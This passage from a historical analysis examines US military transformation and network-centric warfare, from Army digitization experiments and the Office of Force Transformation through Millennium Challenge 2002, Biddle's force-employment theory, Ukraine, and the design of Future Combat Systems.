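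The map of friendly units worked well, and soldiers liked it. The picture of the enemy was less accurate and often less timely than the Army wanted, as one would expect when friendly vehicles report their own positions and enemy crews are hiding. The Tactical Internet was sometimes overloaded with traffic. Hanna also found that the network was more useful to senior commanders than to soldiers in contact with the enemy, who had little time to look at a screen and depended on voice radio, partly because a voice conveys urgency. The version for soldiers on foot needed 70 pounds of batteries for a day's use.

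Two independent test offices were harsher. According to GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1998), they found that too many messages failed to arrive, digital connections were inadequate, and the equipment and training were immature.

The Army's testers could not identify any significant increase in the brigade's effectiveness over the ordinary units, according to GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1999). Other Army analysts then fed the data into a computer model, assumed the brigade had relied more heavily on its digital information, and found that it would have fought better. The digitized force also did better on lethality, survivability and control of tempo in a division-level exercise in November 1997, but this was a simulation for headquarters staffs, with no fighting units in the field. GAO judged the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

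The field result does not refute the theory, because one brigade with unfinished equipment could easily miss a real benefit. But the model is weaker support for the theory than it looks. It was built on the assumption that troops would use the information, and whether they could do so in the middle of a battle was one of the main things the Army needed to find out.

The Army went ahead with digitization without knowing whether the computers made a brigade harder to beat. Defense Secretary William Cohen visited the desert during the exercise and came back predicting that information would matter more than muscle on the battlefields of the next century. In July 1997, four months after the exercise, the brigade's computer system won conditional approval to enter full development. The Army planned to spend $20.8 billion on digitization between 2000 and 2005 and to equip its first digital division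 by December 2000, but it put off the computer system's main operational test until November 2001. GAO calculated that the Army would by then have committed $128.5 million to buying the computers.

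## 2001–2006: The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation

In November 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created an Office of Force Transformation and put Arthur Cebrowski, who had just retired from the Navy, in charge of it. George W. Bush had campaigned on transforming the military, but the armed services generally preferred gradual change, and Rumsfeld wanted the office to push them toward experiments. According to the Defense Department's announcement, *Cebrowski Appointed as Director of Force Transformation* (2001), Cebrowski would evaluate each service's transformation efforts, recommend ways to coordinate them and monitor experiments. He reported directly to Rumsfeld and the deputy secretary but could only make recommendations. The services kept their own budgets, so he could not cancel a ship or require the Army to buy a radio.

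POGO's *DOD Office of Force Transformation*, an early profile from a watchdog group, describes about 20 staff in two offices, helped by consultants and outside thinkers such as Krepinevich. The White House asked for about $20 million a year for the office's research. Congress doubled the request for 2005, and by February 2006 the 2005 figure had reached $60.4 million, according to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006). Still, the office's research money from 2003 to 2006 came to less than 1 percent of what the Army spent on FCS.

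The office's small budget let it build prototypes, but it had to persuade others to buy the finished products. It therefore judged each project by whether a service or joint command adopted it.

### What the office built

The project Congress liked best was a small, cheap satellite that the military could launch quickly. Commanders waited weeks or months for information from the large satellites, and the office hoped to get them pictures in less than a day. By July 2005 the first launch was a year late because of rocket problems, as Government Executive's *Lawmakers eye more money for Defense transformation* (2005) reported. A later satellite, TacSat-2, reached orbit in the winter of 2006–07, and the Pentagon opened a permanent office for such satellites in 2007.

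The office also built the Stiletto, a light, fast boat designed to ride smoothly in rough seas. It took part in exercises with the Navy and Southern Command in 2007, but the Navy did not buy a fleet of them. In 2006 the office was still developing Project Sheriff, an armored vehicle for city fighting that would carry ordinary and nonlethal weapons, including a "pain ray" that heats the skin. A related project, Wolf PAC, got as far as a prototype platoon that tested crowd control with the Marines and two regional commands.

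The most ambitious idea was to fire a laser from the ground at a mirror on a drone, which would redirect the beam onto a target over the horizon. Nextgov's *Defense transformation searches for new identity* (2007) described the idea as still conceptual. A small experimental office ought to have some failures, and these were cheap. But none of the projects tested whether networking would make an army harder to beat.

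### The Link 16 study

To answer that question, the office paid for case studies, more than 15 of them by Defense Industry Daily's count. The one with the best numbers is *Air-to-Air Combat With and Without Link 16* (2005), by Daniel Gonzales and three colleagues at RAND. Link 16 is a jam-resistant radio network that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft on a cockpit screen. The researchers reexamined a mid-1990s Air Force comparison of F-15s, which the theory's originators had already used as evidence, and tried to explain its result.

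The Air Force had collected data from more than 12,000 training sorties. Between two and eight "Blue" F-15s fought "Red" opponents, who sometimes outnumbered them two to one. An AWACS radar aircraft directed the Blue side in every fight. Some Blue groups had both Link 16 and voice radio, while the other Blue groups and all the Red pilots had only voice.

By day, Blue fighters with voice radio alone shot down 3.10 opponents for each aircraft they lost, and those with Link 16 shot down 8.11. At night the ratios were 3.62 and 9.40. Link 16 improved the ratio by a factor of about 2.6 in both conditions. At the daytime rates, a force that destroyed 100 enemy fighters would lose about 32 aircraft without the link and 12 with it.

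The researchers attributed the gap to how slowly people talk. A voice channel can carry about three aircraft positions every ten seconds. A fight between two groups of four, plus the AWACS, involves nine aircraft, so reading out every position once takes half a minute. The researchers treated any position more than ten seconds old as useless, because a jet flying at 600 miles an hour covers more than a mile and a half in that time. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, and each can carry one aircraft's position.

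Pilots said that with the screen, they didn't have to build a map in their heads while listening to the radio. A wingman, who normally guards the leader, had time to attack as well. Pilots could also chase an enemy toward colleagues who were waiting with their radars off.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than that for the kill ratios. It rests on formal interviews with two pilots, conversations with four others and a model of one typical fight. The model gave full marks to a position less than a second old and a quarter marks to one up to ten seconds old, so Link 16 was bound to score well. The researchers had no measurements of what pilots knew or decided during the fights, and they called their analysis "not fully conclusive". John Garstka, who helped develop the theory, monitored the study for the office, and the researchers thanked him for "significant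 personal contributions". His involvement is uncomfortable, but it could not have affected the kill ratios, which the Air Force had recorded years earlier.

The kill ratios are good evidence that a data link makes F-15s much more dangerous to opponents who have only voice radio. They provide little evidence about what a network would do for an army. In the fight the researchers modeled, the AWACS radar could see every aircraft, so the network only had to distribute a nearly complete picture. No sensor gives ground forces such a picture, and Task Force XXI had already suggested that finding the enemy was harder for them than sharing what they knew.

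### The Stryker brigade and Iraq

RAND also studied a brigade equipped with the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle, and the Army's digital network. The brigade took part in an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana in May 2003. Aviation Week's *SBCT exercise showed benefits of net-centric operation, RAND says* reports that the brigade had a significant information advantage and was more effective than a light infantry brigade without digital equipment.

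This comparison is closer to a real ground war than the F-15 study, since it involves a whole brigade on difficult terrain. It is also much harder to interpret, because light infantry mostly walks, while the Stryker brigade had armored vehicles and its own reconnaissance squadron. Either could have improved its results without any network. To isolate the network's contribution, the Army would have had to send the same brigade through the same exercise several times, with the network on in some runs and off in others.

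A follow-up, *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007), compared two Stryker brigades with the 101st Airborne Division, which had few digital communications, in northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. These units faced real enemies, but the 101st was several times the size of a brigade, and the units served one after another while the insurgency was changing. A difference between them could easily have come from the size of the force or the year.

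The office also sponsored *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, an Army War College study of the 2003 invasion by Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues. The study could not compare the invasion with a similar one fought without a network. Garstka told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that the network had improved information sharing by a factor of 10 to 100. He meant mainly information about friendly forces, and he conceded that the picture of the enemy was poor, as it had been in Task Force XXI.

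The office promoted the theory without waiting for better evidence. Its booklet *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* describes the theory's main steps as a "working hypothesis", but a few lines later presents the principles as "the new rules" for organizing, training and operating a force. Cebrowski wrote in the same booklet that every service had already based its transformation plan on the theory.

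### Millennium Challenge 2002

A separate organization, US Joint Forces Command, ran the largest exercise of the period. The Pentagon had made the command its main laboratory for transformation, and Congress had ordered an experiment on how US forces would fight after 2010. Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that the exercise took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people at 17 simulation sites and nine training grounds. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, called the exercise "the key to military transformation".

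The planners set the exercise in the Persian Gulf in 2007. The US side, Blue, wanted to defeat a country resembling Iran or Iraq through "rapid decisive operations", which meant using a large database to study the enemy as a system and then striking the points that mattered most. Blue also had weapons that did not yet exist. It fired 117 missile interceptors of one kind, although the Navy did not expect to receive its first 50 until 2008.

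Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side, Red. He already doubted the concepts. In an exercise the year before, the controllers had told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the Blue commander had never known where they were. This time Kernan promised "free play" and said Red could win.

Van Riper assumed that Blue would intercept his radio and telephone traffic, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. When Blue issued an ultimatum with its fleet already in the Gulf, he decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defenses in five or ten minutes. According to Zenko, it sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

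Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon kept secret until 2024, gives a more complicated version of events. A retired naval officer who assessed the damage listed many of the ships as out of action rather than destroyed. The staff also discovered that a fault in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. When the naval officer removed every hit from those missiles, only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, was saved, so the fault does not account for the defeat.

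In a summary dated nine days before the exercise began, Blue's analysts wrote that Red's training looked like preparation for hitting an important US ship with several kinds of weapon at nearly the same moment. On July 26 Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper noticed no reaction. Blue had useful information and did not act on it in time, which is more awkward for the theory than the number of ships.

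The controllers ruled that only four ships had been lost, none of them a major warship, and the exercise went on. Kernan had a practical reason for this. Paratroopers and Marines were available for only 36 hours to practice real landings, and without a fleet there would have been no invasion for them to join.

From July 29 the exercise director sent orders to Red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers forbade Red to shoot at Blue's transport aircraft, told it to leave air defenses in the open and refused its requests to use chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four islands, the controllers had Red's garrisons on two of them surrender. Blue's sensors could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers supplied his location every day from August 5 until Blue killed him on August 9. Van Riper had given up command after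 six days but stayed on as an adviser.

After Van Riper's complaints reached the press, officials insisted that nobody had rigged the exercise and that it had validated all 11 of its main concepts. Van Riper had already written in his report that the exercise could only count as training. He was hardly neutral, since he had set out to expose the concepts' weaknesses, but the command's own 752-page final report supports him on this point. Zenko quotes its admission that "the end state was scripted" and that the scripting guaranteed a Blue victory.

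Restarting the exercise was reasonable, since soldiers often learn more from a second attempt than from stopping early, and Blue did fend off later attacks after adjusting its defenses. But it was unreasonable to claim that a scripted victory had validated the concepts. Van Riper's attack shows how an enemy could avoid the network's sensors by using couriers and signal lamps, which cost almost nothing. It doesn't refute network-centric warfare in general, because it was one surprise attack on a fleet in confined waters, and Blue was largely using familiar tactics.

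### Why the office closed

Cebrowski left in early 2005 because of illness and died that November. In August 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would close the office, and it did so on October 1. Garstka and the office's studies and work on network-centric operations moved to the Pentagon's policy staff. The office's prototypes, research money and four employees went to the director of defense research and engineering.

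Terry Pudas, the acting director, presented this as success. In Satellite Today's *Office of Force Transformation Taking New Shape Inside DoD* (2006), he argued that transformation had become part of the Pentagon's mainstream thinking and no longer needed a separate office. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he was partly right, since the services had written the theory into their plans and the Army was spending billions of dollars on FCS. But adoption is weak evidence that the ideas worked. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that some observers thought "transformation" had become an empty slogan, which officials used to justify proposals whether or not they were related to transformation.

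Others thought the office had depended on Cebrowski. Philip Coyle, a defense analyst quoted in Nextgov's *DOD decides to close Office of Force Transformation* (2006), called him its "power, motivation and inspiration". Kathleen Hicks, a former Pentagon policy official, said the office's role had been unclear since he left. The timing fits this explanation better than a general loss of support, because Rumsfeld was still defense secretary and the office's research budget for 2006 was about three times the original request.

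The third explanation for the office's closure is the Iraq war. By 2006 US forces had spent three years fighting insurgents whom their sensors could rarely tell from civilians. World Politics Review's *The Persistent Temptation of Network-Centric Warfare* argues that the war showed the theory's idea of information dominance was too simple. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain the closure well. If Iraq had turned the Pentagon's leaders against networks, they would have had much more to gain by cutting FCS, which they kept for almost three more years. The war may have made the office easier to close, but the loss of Cebrowski is the more likely cause.

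The move ended the office's independence. In 2007 Pudas still had about 20 people, but they were leading no projects and spent much of their time in meetings. Garstka said the old leadership could pursue project funding without asking for specific permission. Pudas said the Pentagon had embraced network-centric operations, and the military still had to work out how to get a return on the investment.

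## 1996–2007: The argument that how forces fight matters more than technology

While the Pentagon was basing its plans on the Gulf War, the political scientist Stephen Biddle was arguing that most people had misunderstood why the coalition won with so few deaths. About 795,000 coalition troops attacked a large army and only 240 died, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory was more than ten times as high. Even the best published forecast of coalition casualties had been too high by a factor of three.

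*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) found that the usual explanations, such as bombing and the Army's newest tank (the M1A1), could not account for the result of the ground fighting. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of those belonged to divisions that fought back. Marines in 1960s-era tanks also attacked Iraqi armored divisions, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the National Training Center, the resident opposing force, equipped with simulated Soviet T-72s, almost always beat visiting units in M1A1s.

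Other scholars stressed how weak the Iraqis were. Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, complained that American analysts tend to ignore the enemy when they assess a war, and joked that "the Americans gave a war and no one showed up". Biddle agreed that the Iraqis fought badly, but the Republican Guard did fight. Earlier armies had also fought badly against much better ones without losing so lopsidedly, so something had made the same mistakes far more damaging in 1991.

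### The battle of 73 Easting

On February 26, 1991, three US cavalry troops, each about the size of a company, drove through a sandstorm into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. Captain H. R. McMaster's troop had nine tanks and 12 Bradleys. In about 40 minutes it destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armored vehicles. In the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles, and Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

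The Iraqis had parked behind piles of loose sand instead of digging their vehicles into the ground. On a flat plain the piles showed the Americans where to aim, and US tank rounds passed completely through the sand and the vehicle behind it. The brigade's forward observation posts sent no warning. Weeks of air attack had taught Iraqi crews to leave their vehicles and take shelter when they heard explosions, so many of the tanks were probably empty when the Americans opened fire.

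Researchers from DARPA, the Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research center, surveyed the battlefield and interviewed participants. They built a database of what each vehicle had done minute by minute. Analysts could then rerun the battle in an Army computer model, changing one or two conditions at a time. Biddle compared eight versions of the battle.

| US thermal sights | US control of the air | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
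|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Poor positions and no warning, as in 1991 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No warning | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No | Yes | Poor positions | 39 |
| No | Yes | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No | No | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | Poor positions and no warning, but US vehicles arrive strung out | More than 25 |

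Correcting both Iraqi mistakes raised US losses from two vehicles to almost 50 of the 68 in the attack, and reduced Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. Correcting only one mistake added at most three vehicles to US losses. If the effects of the two mistakes had simply added up, correcting both would have raised US losses to about five.

The reason is that the Americans could exploit either mistake on its own. With thermal sights, which detect heat, they could see more than 1,600 meters farther through the sandstorm than the Iraqis could with ordinary sights. They could therefore see a tank above ground before its crew could see them, even if the crew was ready. Digging a tank in made it much safer, unless its crew was in a shelter when the Americans arrived. Only crews who had both dug in and received a warning could stay hidden until the Americans came close enough for them to see.

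Technology made a large difference in these runs. When the Iraqis made both mistakes, the Americans lost two vehicles if they had thermal sights and control of the air, and 40 if they had neither. Biddle argued that the value of weapons depends on how both sides fight, and concluded from this that the Pentagon should not cut training to pay for new weapons.

The weakest part of the experiment is the error-free defense. The model gives every soldier American levels of skill unless an analyst programs in a mistake, so in that run the Americans were in effect fighting other Americans with Iraqi equipment. Few armies are that good, and although the run supports a warning about very skilled enemies, it can't be used to estimate how many of them the Pentagon will face.

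Three sets of critics replied in 1997, and Biddle answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press thought that either skill or technology alone would have produced a rout. He cited Burqan, where Marines without the most advanced equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi al-Batin, where, according to Press, T-72s had failed to penetrate the M1A1's armor even at close range. Biddle replied that defending, as the Marines did at Burqan, usually brings far fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. He added that at least 76 T-72s at Wadi al-Batin had scored between four and 11 hits at point-blank range, yet those hits had destroyed four M1A1s by striking them in the side or rear.

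Biddle makes the stronger argument in this exchange, but their disagreement shows how hard skill is to measure. Press took the short range at Wadi al-Batin as a sign that the Iraqis had defended well, while Biddle concluded the opposite from their marksmanship.

Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited the coalition's better "situation awareness", an explanation close to network-centric warfare. The simulations partly support Mahnken and Watts, since thermal sights and surprise are both advantages in information. But at 73 Easting the Americans had these advantages because each of their tanks had thermal sights and Iraqi lookouts failed to report, neither of which required a network.

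### The modern system

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) extended the argument to land warfare since 1900. By 1914 machine guns and artillery had made moving masses of soldiers across open ground nearly suicidal. By 1918 armies had learned to attack anyway, using a combination of methods Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers use cover, which stops bullets, and concealment, which hides them. They disperse so that one shell cannot kill many of them. Some fire at the defenders to keep their heads down (suppression) while others advance in small groups. Infantry, tanks and artillery protect one another's weak points (combined arms). Defenders spread their positions over a deep area and keep reserves, so an attacker who breaks through one line soon meets another.

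Weapons have since become much more accurate and can reach much farther, but armies still have to find their targets. Each new generation of weapons does more damage to an army that exposes itself, and only a little more to one that stays hidden. New technology therefore widens the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and those that have not, but changes the results surprisingly little when both sides have mastered it. Many armies never do, partly because the system requires junior leaders who make their own decisions, and some governments fear such officers.

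Biddle tested the theory with statistics, more simulations and three case studies. The statistics showed that the usual measures of national strength predict the winner of a war about as well as a coin toss. They were less helpful for testing his theory, because the large datasets on past battles did not record how well troops had dispersed or used cover. Biddle had to test indirect predictions, such as that outcomes should vary more widely over time as some armies fell behind. The findings were mixed when he measured success by the ground an attacker gained.

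Two of the case studies were battles whose outcomes theories based on weapons or numbers get wrong. In March 1918 armies were still using the weapons of the trench stalemate, and the Germans had no overwhelming advantage in numbers, yet they broke through the British lines with the new methods. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood in Normandy, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. They sent their tanks forward in a mass, often without infantry, against a deep defense, and lost more than a third of all the British armor on the continent. The third case was the Gulf War. These cases are good evidence that weapons and numbers can mislead, but nobody can tell from cases chosen this way how often Biddle's theory does better.

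The Dupuy Institute, a research group that specializes in combat data, has questioned whether explanations of victory divide into Biddle's three kinds, based on numbers, technology and force employment. A more serious danger is circular reasoning, because analysts who already know who won will tend to judge the winners skilled. Biddle's list of specific behaviors helps, because a researcher who doesn't know the result can still check whether troops dug in or posted lookouts.

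The theory covers armies fighting over territory in medium- and high-intensity land wars, so it has little bearing on air combat, where the F-15s with Link 16 did so well, or on the hunt for insurgents in a city. It also applies only to war-outcome claims. It gives an official no reason to doubt a capability claim, since thermal sights worked superbly at 73 Easting, and it doesn't help in judging whether an army can buy a new system on time.

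### Afghanistan and Iraq

In the fall of 2001, small teams of US special forces directed precision bombs at Taliban positions in Afghanistan while local militias advanced. The regime fell within weeks. Many commentators concluded that this "Afghan Model" could replace large ground forces elsewhere, though some, including Rumsfeld and Cebrowski, doubted it.

*Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle 2002) drew on interviews with 46 soldiers, airmen and analysts, who described two quite different enemies. Early in the war, Afghan Taliban troops stood on ridge crests, where US observers could sometimes see them from eight to ten kilometers away. On November 18 a Taliban column drove up an exposed road toward the village of Tarin Kowt, and US aircraft shattered it.

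Al Qaeda's mostly foreign fighters were better at hiding. At Bai Beche, enough defenders survived more than two days of heavy bombing to stop the Northern Alliance's first attack. South of Kandahar in December, al Qaeda fighters crept along dry streambeds to within 100 to 200 meters of US and Afghan troops before anyone saw them.

The most striking evidence comes from Operation Anaconda in March 2002. Before the battle, US forces searched an area of about ten kilometers by ten with every available surveillance system, but found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions that troops eventually identified. The true share may have been lower, because some positions may never have been found. US infantry reached one command post that had five craters from 2,000-pound bombs around it and found the garrison still fighting.

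Biddle saw nothing new in this. At Goodwood, the Allies hit seven kilometers of German front with more than 8,700 tons of explosives in under three hours, and enough Germans survived to stop the attack. Precision weapons let far fewer aircraft do the same damage, but crews must first know where to aim. Sensors are still useful, since a commander who knows where even four in ten of the enemy are is much better off than one who knows nothing. But Anaconda shows how risky it would have been to send troops whose safety depended on finding the other six.

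Richard Andres, Craig Wills and Thomas Griffith replied to Biddle in *International Security* in the winter of 2005–06. They thought the Afghan Model could work with much weaker allies than Biddle allowed. An enemy who gathers troops to stop a ground attack gives aircraft a target, but if he scatters them to avoid the bombs, they may be too thinly spread to stop even a modest force. They also pointed to northern Iraq in 2003, where Kurdish fighters with US special forces and air support beat much larger Iraqi formations.

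This is a good reply, because Biddle himself recommends dispersal and the three authors identified a disadvantage of it. Biddle's evidence against them is that attacks by poorly trained or unmotivated allies stalled when al Qaeda stood and fought. Both sides agree that aircraft and ground troops are far stronger together, but they disagree about how good the ground troops have to be. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had too few battles to settle the question.

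After Baghdad fell in three weeks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, supporters of transformation credited speed, precision and better information. In "Speed Kills?" (2007), Biddle argued, much as he had about 1991, that these had worked so well because the Iraqis again exposed themselves and did little to prepare their cities for defense. This may be right, but the invasion is a weaker test than Afghanistan because the Iraqis fought badly almost everywhere. In Afghanistan, American forces used the same weapons against both enemies who hid well and enemies who did not.

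### McMaster's attack on "dominant knowledge"

McMaster had more reason than most officers to believe in American technology, having seen what it did at 73 Easting. Yet in 2003 he finished a monograph, *Crack in the Foundation*, that attacked an assumption behind transformation, that US forces would have "dominant knowledge", a nearly complete and current picture of the enemy. In a later talk published by PolicyEd, he said the fundamental question is whether future war will be certain or uncertain. He expected uncertainty because enemies respond to whatever works. For example, the tank made the machine gun less decisive, and the antitank missile then did the same to the tank.

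McMaster also thought the services had applied to land warfare a confidence that made more sense at sea and in the air. Ships and aircraft have few places to hide. Soldiers on land fight among civilians and may face thousands of targets, according to a History News Network report on another of his talks.

If an army assumes its commanders will know where the enemy is, then heavy armor, reserves and scouts who find the enemy by running into him all look wasteful. According to an essay on History News Network, the Army eliminated or redesigned some of its older kinds of units, partly because planners expected much more certainty. Such units had been critical at Anaconda and in the attack on Baghdad. The essay also describes Tora Bora, where US forces watched the mountains from the air but had too few troops to block the paths out. Many al Qaeda fighters, probably including Osama bin Laden,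 escaped to Pakistan.

Supporters of networks could fairly object that better knowledge helps a commander even if it is imperfect, as Alberts and colleagues had said in 1999. But McMaster was answering a real claim, since Admiral Owens had predicted something very close to perfect knowledge. The objection also fails for any design that has no backup when its information is wrong, such as the thinly armored vehicles of FCS.

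McMaster later called the belief in quick, cheap victory through technology the "vampire fallacy" because it seems impossible to kill, as the Modern War Institute at West Point explains. People still held this belief in October 2020, when a US team failed in a wargame that tested the Pentagon's new concept for fighting a major power. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, blamed an assumption that US forces would have the kind of information dominance they had in 1991, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank.

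### The dispute over Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both sides of the argument had a much larger war to study. Both armies used drones to find targets and passed the locations quickly to their artillery. The Washington Times (2023) reported that military leaders saw a transformation comparable to the arrival of gunpowder.

Biddle disagreed in a *Foreign Affairs* article and a shorter version in Military Times, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with in a year and a half, but tank losses were also heavy in the world wars. Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944, which was possible because factories kept building more. The British lost 98 percent of their tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

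Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. He assumed that it caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and used the Ukrainian government's estimate of the total. By this calculation, artillery caused about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle saw a steady increase of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year, not a revolution. He argued that this was because armies adapt. After Ukraine received American GPS-guided rockets in June 2022, the Russians learned to jam the signal. More important, soldiers on both sides spread out, dug in and hid.

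Three wars are weak evidence of a trend, and a rise from three to eight means that each shell had become more than two and a half times as deadly. If Ukraine exaggerated Russian losses, as governments at war often do, the real increase was smaller, which would support Biddle's argument.

A deeper problem is that these figures measure weapons after armies have adapted to them. If drones force soldiers to live underground and move only in twos and threes, casualties per shell may stay low even though neither army can gather enough troops to attack. Tank losses can mislead in the same way, because a crew that hides its tank miles behind the front will probably keep it but won't accomplish much with it. In November 2023 an article from the U.S. Naval Institute defended maneuver warfare but conceded that current technology favors the defender and that arguments that maneuver is getting harder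 are "not easily dismissed".

Drones have also become much more important since Biddle made these calculations. In 2025 the Ukrainian legislator Roman Kostenko told *The New York Times* that they were causing about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. If that is even roughly right, an estimate that attributes 85 percent of casualties to artillery no longer describes the war. Biddle's broader theory can still hold, because both armies have kept adapting with jammers, nets and wider dispersal, and neither has won easily. The strongest evidence against it would be an easy victory by the side with the new weapon over an army that hides and disperses well.

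But the theory survives partly because what counts as fighting well has changed. Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* (2017) had argued that better sensors made it necessary to reassess how technology and force employment interact. In 1991, a properly dug-in tank crew was hard for an M1A1 to see or hit. A small drone can look down into the same hole and dive through an open hatch. An army that had mastered every method Biddle described in 2004 would still have had to learn, during the war, how to stay hidden from above at all hours.

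## 1999–2003: The design of Future Combat Systems

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the only Army forces that could get there quickly were lightly armored, and the United States took six months to build up the rest. In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, the Army took two months to assemble a force in neighboring Albania. The 78-day war ended without any Army unit going into combat, and RAND reports that Army leaders feared the service was losing its relevance. The Army stayed out of combat only partly because it was slow. President Clinton had announced at the start that he did not intend to send troops to fight in Kosovo, so a faster Army might not have fought either.

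The Army's heavy units were hard to move. A heavy division had 15,000 to 20,000 troops, and according to Government Executive's *Army stakes its future on speed* (2000), its equipment would fill all eight of the Navy's fast transport ships, or fill 120 C-17 cargo jets seven times. Light infantry could fly out within days, but it moved mostly on foot once it landed and had little protection against tanks.

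General Eric Shinseki became the Army's chief of staff less than two weeks after the Kosovo war ended. AUSA's *Washington Update* (1999), an Army association's newsletter, reported that summer that he wanted heavy forces to be more mobile and light forces to be more lethal. In October he told the association that the Army would eventually erase the distinction between heavy and light forces. He said it would be able to put a brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours, a division in 120 hours and five divisions in 30 days, using armored vehicles 50 to 70 percent lighter than existing ones. "We are going for capability and not study," he told reporters afterward, according to the November issue of AUSA's *Washington Update* (1999).

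RAND traced the 96-hour figure to Shinseki's office but found no analysis supporting it. A brigade combat team has 3,000 to 4,000 soldiers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of the Army's Transformation Programs and Possible Alternatives* (2009), and later plans gave an FCS brigade about 320 manned armored vehicles. If each vehicle took up one C-130, a propeller-driven transport that can use short dirt runways, a plane would have to land every 18 minutes for four days and nights, not counting flights for fuel or ammunition. Larger jets could carry several vehicles each, but many countries have few runways and parking areas that can take them. The Army compared sending C-130-sized vehicles from Washington State to Afghanistan by air and by sea, and found the sea route significantly faster.

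Shinseki also wanted an interim force, which the Army equipped with the Stryker, based on an existing Canadian vehicle. The Army signed the contract in November 2000 and had a Stryker brigade in Iraq three years later. FCS was to equip the "Objective Force" that would follow, and it depended on technology that mostly did not exist yet.

### The planned brigade

The full plan had 18 systems, plus the network and the soldiers themselves.

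| Type | Number of systems | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Manned vehicles | 8 | Tank replacement, infantry carrier, cannon, mortar, and vehicles for reconnaissance, command, medical care and repairs |
| Drones | 4 | Four sizes, from one that a small unit could carry to an unmanned helicopter for the brigade |
| Ground robots | 3 | An armed robot, a robot for carrying loads or clearing mines, and a small one for searching buildings |
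| Missile launcher | 1 | A container of guided missiles that soldiers could fire from a distance |
| Ground munition | 1 | A networked replacement for mines |
| Ground sensors | 1 | Devices that soldiers would leave behind to watch an area |

The manned vehicles would share as many parts as possible, which would simplify repairs and training. Of the 320 or so in each brigade, 102 would carry infantry, 60 would replace tanks and 18 would be self-propelled cannons. The Army put off four of the program's 18 systems in 2003 to save money, then restored them a year later.

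Everything else in FCS depended on the network. But the Army's requirements specified radios and network equipment from two unfinished programs outside FCS, the Joint Tactical Radio System and the Warfighter Information Network–Tactical. The designers of FCS therefore had little control over the technology they needed most and little freedom to choose a substitute.

### Trading armor for information

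An M-1 Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons, and the Army wanted its replacement to weigh less than 20. The replacement would have much less armor, so its crew would have to shoot before the enemy did.

Suppose two men with an antitank missile are waiting behind a wall. A sensor has to detect them, and somebody has to identify them as enemies rather than farmers. Software has to combine this sighting with others so that the map doesn't show one pair of men as three pairs. The network has to transmit the result, a commander has to decide what to do, and a weapon has to hit the men before they shoot or move. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each is the chance that a step works if the earlier ones have.

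| Case | Detect | Identify | Fuse | Transmit | Decide | Fire | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link strong | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 74% |
| Identification weak | 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 39% |
| Identification weak, the rest perfect | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows why better radios or missiles can't make up for a force's inability to tell fighters from civilians. Even if every link works 99 percent of the time, the whole chain works 94 percent of the time, and a crew that meets ten such ambushes has about a 45 percent chance that at least one enemy shoots first.

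Backup sensors improve these odds. If two drones each have an 80 percent chance of spotting the men, and they fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will spot them. But if the men are under a roof, both drones will probably miss them. An Abrams crew can drive into the same ambush, but the tank's armor gives them a good chance of surviving.

The Army planned to protect FCS vehicles with some armor and a device to shoot down incoming missiles, as well as with information. Former officials stressed to RAND that they had never counted on perfect intelligence, and their 2002 plan accepted that commanders would face some uncertainty. But the plan also called for a nearly perfect battlefield map, with "no appreciable difference" from tactical reality.

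Before the program entered full development, Army and industry teams modeled the trade of armor for networked information and found that the network would always fail in some situations. Officers who wrote the requirements responded by asking for more armor, which pushed the vehicles over their weight limit. The request was sensible given the danger, but it undermined the reason for building light vehicles.

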